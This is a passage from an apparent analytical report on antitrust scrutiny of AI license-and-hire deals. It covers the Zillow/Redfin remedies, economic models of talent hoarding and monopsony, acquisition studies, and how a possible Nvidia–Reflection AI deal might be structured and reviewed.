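Section 7 carries no fines, and the daily HSR penalties apply only if the companies should have filed. Zillow and Redfin agreed to pay the states $2 million, according to the Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General Jones Stops Illegal Scheme to Eliminate Competition in Virginia* (2026). That is 2% of what Zillow had paid Redfin. Private companies harmed by an illegal acquisition can also sue for damages.

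A court could change the license. The settlement kept Zillow's license to Redfin but removed the terms that stopped Redfin from competing. An agency would have less to remove from a license that is already non-exclusive, but it could demand that the buyer share its later improvements with the startup or its rivals. That would matter more in Groq's case, since Nvidia expected much of the deal's value to come from future development. Ending the license would be harsher, because the engineers could no longer use the startup's protected technology and the buyer might have to withdraw products. A judge might hesitate to do that, since it would hurt the buyer's customers without necessarily reviving the startup.

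Divestiture, the usual remedy for an illegal merger, works best when the buyer owns something it can sell. Meta could sell its 49% of Scale AI, but Nvidia has no shares in Groq and can't sell the employees it hired from the company.

The agency could also try to rebuild the remaining company. Redfin must restart its apartment advertising business within six months of the judge signing the order, hire a general manager and sales staff, and spend millions of dollars on the business, or face penalties. The FTC said this was faster and more certain than what it could have won at trial. But Redfin still had its websites, and the mortgage company Rocket had bought it in July 2025. A startup that has paid most of its license fee to investors may have neither a product nor the money to start again, unless the court makes the buyer pay.

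#### Why the engineers can't be ordered back

US courts don't force people to work for a particular employer. They could limit the buyer's future hiring, or even stop it from employing the people it had already hired. But stopping it from employing those people would punish them without returning them to the startup.

The FTC's *Stipulated Final Order for Equitable Relief* (2026) therefore makes it easier for Zillow employees to move to Redfin. For a year, Zillow must give Redfin the names and pay of relevant employees on request, let Redfin interview them privately, release them from non-compete agreements, and make no counteroffers. Where necessary, it must let their benefits vest immediately. For two years, Zillow also can't try to recruit Redfin's rental advertising staff.

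These terms cover sales, marketing and customer service staff, but not Zillow's most senior executives. An AI case would mostly involve founders and researchers, who are harder to replace. Immediate vesting could help a lot, since unvested stock often keeps them at the buyer. But to return, they would still have to prefer a weakened startup to a rich employer or any other AI company that made them an offer.

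This weakens the agency's bargaining position. Much of the price in the Groq deal, for example, was for people whom no court can send back. Even if the buyer lost completely, it would keep most of the team, so it has less reason to settle on tough terms. The agency still has some leverage, because a trial would cost the buyer money, expose its internal documents and put the license at risk.

### The FTC's move to federal court

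The FTC used to ask a federal court to block a merger temporarily while its own in-house court decided whether the deal was legal (WilmerHale, *The FTC’s Henkel/A-Paint Challenge*, 2026). On February 20, 2026, FTC Chair Ferguson said the agency should bring its merger challenges directly in federal court (Perlman, *FTC Chair Wants Merger Cases Filed Only In Fed. Court*, 2026). The DOJ has always had to file in federal court, so the change doesn't affect the Groq investigation.

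The FTC has already won a case this way. It sued in December 2025 to stop Henkel, the maker of Loctite, from merging with A-Paint, and a New York judge blocked the deal on August 14, 2026, according to ION Analytics. McDermott's *US M&A activity* notes that the FTC must now meet the higher standard for a permanent injunction, but that its commissioners can negotiate a settlement during the case.

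Under Ferguson's policy, the FTC can no longer try a case against a completed deal before its own judge first, as it did with Chicago Bridge. It would have to persuade a federal judge from the start that a license and a team are assets, which no court seems to have accepted. If the FTC won, it would get an enforceable order sooner. It had already taken the Zillow case to federal court before Ferguson announced the policy.

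### How much should a buyer worry?

Law firms tell buyers to take the risk of a later challenge seriously. Arnold & Porter draws that lesson from the Zillow case, and rightly notes that labeling a deal a partnership or a license didn't protect the companies. A buyer should expect a challenge if it licenses technology from a direct rival in a concentrated market and gets the rival's promise not to compete.

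The record suggests a much smaller risk for the AI deals made so far. The Congressional Research Service describes challenges to completed mergers as rare. More than two and a half years after the Inflection deal, no agency has publicly challenged it or any similar deal in a US court. Calvani and Hedge say agencies that do challenge a completed deal tend to act soon after it closes. If so, Microsoft and Amazon probably face little risk of a lawsuit over their 2024 deals, but Nvidia's deals with Groq and Poolside are recent enough that a lawsuit remains a realistic possibility.

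## Do license-and-hire deals harm competition?

Some license-and-hire deals could harm competition, but nobody seems to have measured whether any has. In economic models, hiring a startup's team can leave consumers or workers worse off even if the startup doesn't compete with the buyer. The harm disappears in these models under certain conditions, some of which seem to hold in AI. The available data come almost entirely from ordinary purchases of startups, in which most of the staff had no say.

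### Removing a young rival

A large company might hire a startup's team to stop the startup from becoming a competitor. Economists call a purchase with that aim a "killer acquisition". The best estimate of how common these are comes from the drug industry, where Cunningham, Ederer and Ma put them at 5.3% to 7.4% of all acquisitions (cited in Benkert, Letina and Liu, *Startup Acquisitions*, 2023). There seems to be no comparable figure for technology companies. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories* describes the evidence from digital markets as limited.

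The drug figure is a poor guide to license-and-hire deals. A company that buys a drug project outright can shelve it, but one with a non-exclusive license can't stop the startup from continuing its work. The startup may no longer have the people to do so, however. The licensee may also want to use the technology, as Nvidia did with Groq's.

Customers can lose a choice even if the buyer uses everything it licensed. Groq's former engineers now design chips for Nvidia, so the two design teams no longer compete for customers. Fridman (2026) argues that Microsoft's deal with Inflection had nearly the same competitive effect as an ordinary acquisition. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the effect was harmful. Britain's CMA also treated the deal as a merger and still cleared it.

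The buyer may also stop innovating in the field in which it hired the team, which panelists in a discussion summarized by Cornerstone Research called a "reverse killer acquisition." Nvidia, for instance, might have designed its own low-latency chip if it hadn't been able to license Groq's. Outsiders can't easily detect this kind of loss if the company never started the project.

FTC chairman Ferguson doubts that killer acquisitions are common among developers of language models. "The LLM market is so competitive right now," he told MLex in June 2026, adding that companies are more likely to buy technology to improve their own products than to eliminate a rival. He said killer acquisitions are hard to identify in any industry, and especially in AI, where companies' positions change quickly. He would act on documents showing that a buyer meant to eliminate a threat, but he doesn't expect to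 find such deals just by scanning the market.

Ferguson's point about competition is much weaker for chips, where Nvidia's position is far stronger than any one developer's position in language models. He also said he gets "a little nervous" whenever he sees a license-and-hire deal worth a billion dollars, and that the continued growth of these deals fills him with "some alarm".

### Hiring people to keep them from competitors

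In January 2026, FTC commissioner Meador warned that companies may hire people to keep rivals from getting them, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". His warning quoted *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*, a December 2025 report by Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues at the consulting firm Analysis Group. The passage he quoted summarizes other people's argument, and he left out the several reasons the report then gives to doubt it. The report concludes that too much enforcement could discourage investment in startups.

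Benkert and colleagues model this argument formally and call the practice "talent hoarding". In their model, two equal companies compete with each other, and a startup operates in an unrelated market, so neither company has reason to fear it as a rival. Either company could buy the startup, close it and use its team. Each privately knows whether it is a good or poor match for the team. A good match creates more profit than the buyer and startup earned separately, and a poor match creates less. One company finds the startup first and can make an offer before the other.

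A well-matched company always buys. Surprisingly, a poorly matched one may also buy, even though it loses money on the purchase itself.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each company earns 10 and the startup earns 2. The first company is a poor match for the startup. If it buys the startup for 2, its profit before the purchase price rises only to 11, leaving it with 9, a loss of 1. If it doesn't buy, a well-matched competitor might, which would cut the first company's profit from 10 to 7, a loss of 3. Buying is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the competitor is well matched is at least one in three. In general, hoarding, or buying a startup to keep it from a competitor, is worthwhile when that chance is at least the loss on the purchase divided by the loss if a well-matched competitor buys the startup.

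Consumers lose the startup's product, but they gain something when the buyer becomes more efficient. Suppose their total benefit is 10 if nobody buys the startup, 12 if a well-matched company does and 8 if a poorly matched one does.

| Chance of a good match | Who buys | Effect on consumers, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 3 | Only well-matched companies | They gain |
| From 1 in 3 to 1 in 2 | Both kinds | They lose |
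| Above 1 in 2 | Both kinds, but mostly well-matched ones | They gain |

With these figures, a ban would help consumers only in the middle range. A regulator usually can't see how good a match is, so it would have trouble knowing when to step in. If the startup's product has no value because the business isn't viable, the purchase always helps consumers. This could apply to some AI startups that were running out of money.

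The model depends on the difference between people and technology. If a competitor could make better use of a company's patent, the company can license it and both can profit. The company can't license out its employees, so the best it can do is try to keep them from leaving. The economists also find that hoarding increases hiring in good times and can increase layoffs in a recession.

#### When hoarding stops paying

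Hoarding is less likely if both companies already know about the startup, because the well-matched one can then usually outbid the other. It is also less likely if the founders can bargain for a larger share of the gains. It disappears when there are very many competitors, because no single competitor's improvement does much damage. But a dominant company has more reason to hoard, because it has more to lose from a stronger challenger.

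Nvidia fits some of these conditions better than others. Its dominance in data center chips makes hoarding more tempting. But the model best fits small, little-known startups, and every large AI company knew about Inflection, Character.AI and Groq. The startups' founders could presumably also bargain hard.

Caminade and colleagues think a company under heavy pressure to innovate is unlikely to buy a team it can't use well, and doubt that it could keep skilled people who had little to do. That is plausible, though such a company also has more to fear from its rivals. The model's creators are more worried about AI, and argue in a later article, PYMNTS's *Acquihires* (2025), that these deals need closer scrutiny because elite technical teams are scarce.

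### Weakening competition for skilled workers

A buyer may have a reason besides heading off lawsuits to pay a startup's investors instead of simply offering its engineers higher salaries. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024) argue in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* that paying the investors can give the buyer monopsony power, which is an employer's power to pay less because its workers have few other places to go.

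The basic model has one startup, one essential employee and one large company. The employee enjoys working at the startup, perhaps because she believes in its mission, and she values this on top of her wage. The large company can try to poach her, in which case the startup makes a competing offer, or it can buy the startup first and then offer her a job with nobody bidding against it.

Suppose an employee produces 10 at the startup and 14 at the large company, enjoys the startup as much as an extra 3 in pay, and won't work for less than 2. To poach her, the company must beat the startup's best offer of 10 and make up for the 3, so it pays her 13. If it buys the startup instead, it pays the investors 8, which is what they would earn by keeping her at a wage of 2, and then pays her 2, for a total of 10. The company saves 3, the value of her enjoyment, and she gets 2 instead of 13.

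The purchase can also move her to a job where she creates less value. If she produces only 12 at the large company, it won't pay 13 to poach her. She stays at the startup, where her work and her enjoyment are together worth 13. But the company can still buy the startup for 8 and pay her 2, making a profit of 2, even though the move reduces the total value from 13 to 12.

An extended version of the model doesn't need to assume that she enjoys working at the startup. If the company can credibly threaten to poach her after a failed bid, the investors know that keeping her will be expensive, so they sell the startup cheaply. The company may then buy it even if she would be more productive staying there.

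#### When poaching is better or workers gain

Direct hiring can be cheaper than buying the startup if the startup bargains well or the buyer needs only some of the staff. In the second case, buying the startup would mean paying investors for employees the buyer doesn't want. With the figures above and a team of similar employees who each produce 14 at the buyer, buying the startup is better than direct hiring only if the buyer can use more than about 73% of the team.

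The result for workers reverses if the employee can veto the sale, because she can refuse any deal that leaves her worse off. Shares without a veto don't protect her. The harm also shrinks if other companies want to hire her. Bar-Isaac and colleagues assume that few employers can make full use of her skills, and they note that competition from other potential buyers would make the acquisition less attractive. Talent hoarding, by contrast, requires a competitor that could use the team, so the two models fit rather different labor markets.

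In *Anticompetitive Effects of Acquihires*, a December 2025 PYMNTS article, the three economists extend their argument to license-and-hire deals. A large license fee, like a purchase price, can persuade investors to let the startup stop competing as an employer. The startup still exists but no longer competes to keep its own team.

The model describes ordinary engineers better than founders. Founders help negotiate these deals and can refuse to go, which gives them something close to a veto. The reported value of Suleyman's package at Microsoft also suggests that he had alternatives. An engineer who learns of the deal on the day it is announced has much less influence. Even so, Caminade and colleagues cite findings by European and Japanese authorities that competition for AI talent is lively. They also cite the economist Luis Garicano, who doubts that anyone can hold down the pay of top researchers.

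### A chip supplier with its own model developer

Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and also develops its own models, so it could favor a team it had hired, or a developer it had bought, over its customers. It might supply that team or developer with new chips first, charge it less, or share technical details with it early. Competing developers would then train their models later or at higher cost. Economists call it foreclosure when a company holds back its competitors by using its control of something they need.

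Foreclosure theory also applies to skilled workers. Cestone's *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power Discussion* treats skilled labor as an essential input that a company can lock up to keep competitors from entering or growing. There seems to be no published study of a chip supplier favoring its own AI developer, but Caminade and colleagues report that several authorities have warned of bottlenecks in the generative AI supply chain that could hold back smaller companies.

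Favoring its own developer also costs the supplier money. Suppose it refuses to sell $1 billion of chips to a competing developer and loses $600 million in profit as a result. If the supplier owns all of its developer, the refusal is profitable only if that developer gains more than $600 million. With a 9% stake, the required gain rises to almost $6.7 billion. A small stake therefore gives a supplier much less reason to discriminate than a team of its own.

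If chips are scarce, however, the supplier can sell the $1 billion of chips to somebody else and lose almost nothing by playing favorites. The European Commission found in the Run:ai case that Nvidia had no incentive to make its chips work badly with competing software, but that finding doesn't address who gets chips first.

Nvidia also has a reason to want other developers to do well, since they buy its chips. Its own models are open-weight, so it earns little directly when users switch to them. That weakens its motive for foreclosure, unless the models help it sell more chips or keep developers from moving to another supplier's chips.

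### What happened after ordinary acquisitions

Three large studies compare the staff of acquired startups with similar employees whom the buyer hired directly or already employed. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census records on high-tech startups acquired between 1990 and 2011. Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, matched two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies to more than 30 million resumes. Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025), in *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, collected data on about 1,200 acquisitions by Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm, and could trace the staff of 606 of the startups.

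| Study | Staff of purchased startups | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | 33% left in the first year | 12% of regular hires left |
| Ng and Stuart | Stayed 1.75 years | Direct hires stayed 3.1 years |
| Ederer and colleagues | More than half left within three years | Retention at the buyer was 5 to 44 percentage points higher |

(The figures in the first row come from Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, who reported on an earlier version of Kim's paper. Those in the second row come from Bar-Isaac and colleagues' summary.)

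Ng and Stuart report that senior and highly educated staff were especially likely to leave the buyer. This somewhat eases the concern about hoarding talent, because the people a buyer would most want to keep from its competitors are the hardest to retain. It does less to ease the concern about losing a rival, because the startup may be gone by the time its engineers leave the buyer.

The studies probably overstate how quickly people would leave after a license-and-hire deal. Kim argues that turnover is high because most employees of a purchased startup don't choose their new employer and may not fit in there. In a license-and-hire deal, each person can decline the offer, so those who accept should behave more like regular hires and stay longer. Kim also left founders out of his main analysis, although they are often the people an AI buyer wants most.

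Older deals were also much smaller. Bar-Isaac and colleagues cite a study of 98 technology acqui-hires from 2009 to 2013, in which the average deal involved about six workers and most cost between $2.5 million and $7.5 million. Ninety percent of the workers stayed for more than a year.

#### Did the buyers bury the technology?

Ederer and colleagues found little sign of that in patents. Patenting in a startup's field usually rose before the purchase, which suggests that buyers were following promising technology. It kept rising afterward only if further acquisitions followed in the same field. After the purchase, other inventors, including those at outside companies, also cited the startups' patents more often than comparable patents.

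The increase in citations was smaller when the buyer kept more of the startup's staff. The economists suggest that people who leave spread their knowledge. If so, less knowledge might spread after a license-and-hire deal that keeps a team together for longer.

These results don't measure how often buyers close a competing product. Most of the startups had no patents. The share that did ranged from 17% for Facebook's purchases to 70% for Qualcomm's. A buyer can also cancel a product while other companies still cite the product's patents. The eight companies' combined share of a field's patents was larger after more acquisitions in that field, so knowledge may have spread while ownership became more concentrated.

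Individual acquisitions provide evidence on both sides. Facebook bought the file-sharing service Drop.io in 2010 and promptly shut it down. Snap bought the mapping app Zenly and later closed it, although it had more than 15 million daily users. But Android was close to shutting down when Google bought it.

### The case for allowing the deals

Investors are more willing to fund startups if they can get their money back when a startup doesn't grow into a large independent company. Caminade and colleagues cite work by Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, who found that investors did well from the Inflection, Character.AI and Scale AI deals. The same researchers warn that more scrutiny could reduce investment. But investors in Prompt AI, whose team Apple hired in October 2025, reportedly didn't recover all their money.

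By contrast, Siegel Singh (2026) argues in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* that the trend threatens future innovation. Both effects could be real, since the prospect of a deal may encourage people to start more companies while the deals leave fewer of them to challenge the largest firms.

Speed is a more direct benefit. According to the American Action Forum, a buyer can put a new team to work within weeks. Hiring a whole team also has advantages over recruiting its members separately. Kim points out that colleagues who have worked together for years may be more productive as a group, and that an outsider often can't tell which of them did the best work.

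A startup that can't afford enough computing power may fail without a deal. The CMA expected little from Inflection on its own, partly because the company had limited ability to raise the money its models needed. In such cases, a deal does little harm to competition and gives the engineers the chips they need to continue their work. This defense is much weaker when other investors would have funded the startup.

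Engineers also benefit from being free to change jobs, and some later use that freedom to compete. Toby Stuart, in Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, says acquired employees often leave with enough money and experience to found a new company. This argument depends on whether their contracts let them compete. Caminade and colleagues report that Portugal's competition authority found non-compete clauses in some AI developers' contracts, while the European Commission said such clauses weren't widespread in AI.

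### What is still unknown about the AI deals

License-and-hire deals are too few for the statistical methods used on ordinary acquisitions. Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, counted only five notable ones in two years. The deals are also recent, so nobody can calculate a three-year retention rate for Inflection's staff until March 2027. Nvidia made its offers to Poolside's employees only in August 2026.

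Public resumes could provide some useful evidence sooner. They would show whether Adept's former engineers are still at Amazon and Character.AI's are still at Google, and what they say they work on. If many of them did little before leaving, that would support the hoarding theory. To test the theory about employers' power, researchers would need to compare ordinary engineers' pay with what rival companies offered them, but public reports mostly cover founders and investors.

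It is also unclear whether any other company has licensed technology from Inflection, Adept or Groq on similar terms to the buyer's. Several such licenses would greatly strengthen the claim that a non-exclusive license keeps the technology available to competitors. It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the deals. Groq might have won OpenAI as a customer and become a serious competitor in inference, or it might have run out of money.

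## How would a Reflection AI deal compare with the earlier ones?

A license-and-hire deal for Reflection would look most like Nvidia's deal with Poolside, another developer of an open coding model. But it would probably be harder to arrange, because Reflection has already given away the weights of the only model it has released, and its reported valuation is about twice Poolside's. No terms of a Reflection deal are public, so this comparison is based on what the two companies own, owe and sell.

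| | Reflection (possible deal) | Poolside | Groq | Inflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's earlier stake | $800 million invested, perhaps 7% to 9% (inferred) | Unclear | None reported | Disputed |
| Do they compete? | Yes, in open-weight models | Yes, in open-weight models | Yes, in inference chips | Yes, in chatbots, but weakly |
| Is the buyer a supplier? | Yes, of chips, through cloud companies | Presumably, of chips (inferred) | None reported | None reported |
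| Valuation or fee | $25 billion valuation, sought or obtained | $12 billion valuation plus a $6 billion fee | $17 billion fee | $4 billion valuation, $650 million fee |
| What there is to license | Unreleased models, data, training code (inferred) | Model-building software | Chip technology | Language models |
| What remains | Government agreements, computing contracts (inferred) | Founders and $1 billion of new money | A cloud business | An AI studio for businesses |

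The estimate of Nvidia's stake assumes that Nvidia invested the whole $800 million in the October 2025 round, as the news aggregator Particle News reports, and that the 2026 round closed on the reported terms without Nvidia taking part. The lower figure applies if the 2025 valuation excluded the money raised in that round.

At the price of the 2026 round, another $300 million to $800 million of new voting shares would take Nvidia past 10%, the limit for passive investors under the HSR Act. If Nvidia copied the Poolside deal and invested $1 billion alongside the license, it would probably have to file for the shares. The agencies could then learn about the license and the hiring before the share purchase closed. Nvidia could avoid filing by buying no shares, as with Groq, or delay it by buying convertible notes.

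### What could a license add to a model anyone can download?

Reflection published Beam's weights on October 16, 2026, six days after the Financial Times story. The weights are under the Apache 2.0 license, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). This standard license lets anyone use, change and sell the material without paying a fee. People who pass it on must include the license, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed.

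Nvidia could therefore already fine-tune Beam and sell the result without paying Reflection, so an exemption from the license conditions would be worth very little to it. An exemption would be worth more for Meta's latest open model, Muse Spark Open. Marshall reports that Meta requires a separate agreement from any company with over $20 million in revenue that sells access to that model.

Reflection also published code templates for fine-tuning Beam, tools for testing the results, and a small "drafter" model that makes Beam cheaper to run (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). More recipes were due within days. These releases help other developers adapt Beam, but they aren't enough to build a similar model from scratch. In 2025, Reflection planned to keep its datasets and full training pipelines private and sell services based on them, according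 to Particle News.

A license could still give Nvidia several things, though whether Nvidia wants any of them is a guess:

- **Unreleased models.** Reflection planned a larger model for early 2027, according to a report in The Information cited by the forecaster FutureSearch.
- **Training data.** Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) before teaching it to carry out tasks, Constantin reports.
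- **Practice tasks.** Beam then made more than 100 million attempts at tasks and was rewarded for good results. The tasks and the software that scored them would be useful for training other models, and the weights don't contain them.
- **Training code.** Deutscher describes a system that returns a training run to an earlier point when it finds certain data errors. Reflection intends to share some of what it learned, but not necessarily the whole system.
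- **Legal protection.** Reflection's former employees could use its confidential know-how at Nvidia without risking a lawsuit.

The Poolside deal shows that Nvidia will pay a lot for model-building software even when the model is open. But Nvidia now has a license to Poolside's software, so it presumably has less need for a second system. If it paid Reflection a similar fee, more of the money would look like payment for staff.

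Open weights also change the argument about competition. A rival chip maker that wants Groq's technology needs Groq's agreement, but a rival AI developer can download Beam. Reflection can't withdraw the permission it has already given to use the model, and neither could Nvidia if it bought the whole company. This permission protects access to the current model much better than a promise that Nvidia's license is non-exclusive.

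Another company could improve Beam for a while, but it would need its own data and training system to build a successor.

### What do Nvidia's own models and chip sales add to the concern?

Nvidia already competes with Reflection. In early October, Nvidia's Nemotron was the most-used American model on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to different models, according to Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*. It ranked sixth overall, and the next American open model, from OpenAI, ranked 19th. Reflection evidently sees Nvidia as a competitor too, since it compared Beam with Nemotron 3 Ultra when it announced Beam.

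The two companies' license terms can also be similar. Nemotron's licenses vary by release, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, and at least one version has a permissive license called OpenMDW-1.1. Because both companies give weights away, a loss of competition between them could lead to fewer releases, weaker models or stricter licenses rather than a higher price for downloads.

How serious that loss would be depends on which models count as alternatives. Among all open models, Beam trails the leaders. It came tenth on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, scoring 30 against the top model's 46, according to FutureSearch. Its strength is cost, since it can finish tasks with fewer tokens than many models of its size. Nvidia could argue, as Microsoft did successfully with Inflection, that customers would lose little.

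A narrower market definition would help the agencies. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that can't or don't want to use Chinese models. Those customers have far fewer open models to choose from, and Nvidia has already offered jobs to the people behind one of them, Poolside's Laguna. But they still have some good alternatives. Meta released Muse Spark Open the day before Beam's weights came out and called it the most capable American open-weight model so far.

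Nvidia's chip business raises a different concern, foreclosure. Reflection trained Beam on up to 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Reflection's rivals need similar hardware. Nvidia can also learn something about its customers' plans from their orders. After Meta's investment, Google and OpenAI could stop using Scale AI, but most developers would find it much harder to stop using Nvidia's chips.

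Nvidia already has this conflict of interest because of Nemotron and the Poolside deal. Hiring Reflection's team would strengthen it somewhat. The pending purchase of Hugging Face, which hosts Beam's weights, would create another, because Nvidia would run the main site where its competitors publish their models.

### What would be hard to leave behind?

Groq kept a cloud service that could continue without its chip designers. Reflection would have less of a business to continue if it lost its model developers. Its own hosted version of Beam was free during a public test in October, and it made its main commitments on the assumption that it would keep building models.

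#### Government customers

In May 2026 Reflection agreed to supply models to the Department of Energy and the Department of War, according to Forlini. FutureSearch adds that the Energy agreement covers 17 national laboratories and the War agreement covers classified networks. It describes both agreements, and one for a planned data center in South Korea, as memoranda without prices.

The agencies could keep running Beam if Reflection lost its staff. But they would presumably want someone to fix security problems and supply newer versions, and Reflection might be unable to do that without its researchers. Nvidia could take over the agreements, but that would make the deal look more like buying a business. In the Zillow case, the FTC counted customer relationships among the acquired assets. Nvidia avoided this problem in its Groq deal by leaving the customer contracts with Groq.

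#### Computing contracts

Reflection's contract with SpaceX is reportedly worth $6.3 billion, or $150 million a month for 42 months. But according to FutureSearch, either side can end it with 90 days' notice. If so, Reflection is bound to pay only about $450 million, and the contract is a fairly weak reason for Nvidia to avoid buying the whole company.

Reflection also agreed to spend $1 billion on computing from the cloud provider Nebius, according to *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (Constantin, 2026). How easily Reflection could leave that contract is not public.

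The company that remained after such a deal couldn't pay these bills from sales. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Reflection's annualized revenue will reach $60 million by the end of 2027, while the SpaceX contract alone costs $1.8 billion a year. The remaining company would have to cancel the capacity, resell it or pay for it with Nvidia's money. Nvidia might want the capacity for the team it hired, but taking over the contracts would weaken its claim that it had only licensed technology and hired people.

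#### Investors

Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion, so a deal that only returned investors' money, as Adept's roughly did, would have to pay out about that much. But investors who bought shares at a $25 billion valuation will be less satisfied with a refund than those who invested at $545 million.

If Reflection paid the same dividend on every share, it would have to distribute $27.5 billion for the newest investors to get their money back in cash, far more than Nvidia paid for the Groq license. The total could be much lower if those investors have a right to be paid first, or if they keep shares in a company that still has value. As a shareholder, Nvidia would get part of any dividend back.

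The Poolside deal offers a possible compromise, in which investors receive a license fee and the founders stay to run a company with new money. At Poolside's rate of about $55 million per job offer, hiring all of Reflection's roughly 230 staff would cost $12.7 billion. This is only a crude guide, since Nvidia may have little interest in much of the staff, but it suggests that a fee in line with the Poolside deal could leave Reflection's newest investors well short of recovering their investment, unless the remaining company kept much of its value.

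### Would the administration's interest help or hurt?

The Financial Times reports that the administration hopes Reflection will rival Chinese open models. That hope fits the administration's wider policy. In August 2026, according to FutureSearch, the White House exempted American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews. The exemption also helps Nvidia and Meta, so it shows support for American open models in general more than for Reflection in particular.

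This could lower the antitrust risk. Beam is still behind the best Chinese models, and Nvidia could give the team more chips and money than the team could easily get alone. Officials who mainly want a strong American open model might not care whether it is called Beam or Nemotron. Nvidia could also point to its public support for open weights. Its policy statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which both companies signed, argues that open-weight AI can "strengthen competition".

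On the other hand, an administration that wants an American rival to DeepSeek may not want to lose one of the few startups trying to build one. If Nvidia hired the researchers and later lost interest in open models, the government would have fewer alternatives. The Energy and War Departments would also have reason to complain if their supplier stopped developing new models. A deal that reduced the number of American open-model developers would also fit badly with the statement Nvidia signed.

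The interest probably matters most for the choice of structure. A larger investment or more chips would fit the reported hope best, because Reflection would keep its team. A license-and-hire deal that moved the team to Nvidia would fit it worst, unless Nvidia made a credible promise to keep releasing the team's models. The interest doesn't change whether the parties have to file, but it could affect how closely the agencies review the deal. The Financial Times's account doesn't name any official or say what the administration thinks of a deal with Nvidia.

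### What does the Groq investigation change?

A Reflection deal would be at least Nvidia's third license-and-hire deal. Nvidia signed the Poolside deal in August 2026, months after the Justice Department reportedly began investigating the Groq deal. The investigation evidently hasn't stopped Nvidia from using this structure, although it isn't known how much Nvidia had heard from the department when it signed the Poolside deal.

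The main difference is that the department already has investigators who know how Nvidia structures these deals. It could ask for documents about Reflection without waiting for a filing. Nvidia's executives also know that the department may read whatever they write about the choice of structure, so they may write more carefully than they did in 2025, which would make their documents less useful as evidence of purpose.

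If Nvidia used the same structure again, the department could argue that three license-and-hire deals in less than two years show a policy of avoiding review. Nvidia could answer that it uses these deals to hire teams when it doesn't want the rest of the business, and that it bought Hugging Face outright when it wanted the whole company. That answer would be stronger if Reflection still had a real business after the deal.

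Nvidia's best defense in the Groq case is that Groq still has a working business. That defense would be much weaker for a Reflection deal if Reflection lost nearly all its researchers. The Poolside deal, in which the founders stay with the company, would be a safer one for Nvidia to copy.

If the department concluded that Nvidia should have reported the Groq deal, Nvidia would have trouble claiming that it had misunderstood the rules when it signed a similar deal afterward. A settlement could also require Nvidia to give notice of future deals. If the department closed the case without action, Nvidia would have more reason to use the structure again, though closing an investigation isn't a ruling that the deal was legal.

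### Which published facts would reveal the structure?

The companies' first announcement would probably settle most of it. Some details are more informative than whether they use the word "acquisition".

| Published fact | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| An expected closing date months away, subject to regulators' approval | A purchase of the company, or of enough shares to need a review |
| Laskin and Antonoglou join Nvidia and Reflection names a new chief executive | A license-and-hire deal like Groq's |
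| The founders stay, but Nvidia makes job offers to a named team | A license-and-hire deal like Poolside's |
| Nvidia reports goodwill but no equity interests | A license and a team that Nvidia treats as a business |
| Nvidia reports only a larger investment or chip sales | No license-and-hire deal |
| The FTC publishes a notice of early termination | The parties filed, and the agencies let them close early |

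Nvidia published its last annual report in late February, so the next one should come out around the same time in 2027. A deal signed in December or January could appear there, as the Groq deal did. The report might include the price and whether Nvidia bought shares, but probably not whether Reflection can license the same technology to Nvidia's competitors. Outsiders would need to see the contract, or hear that a competitor had taken a license, to learn that.
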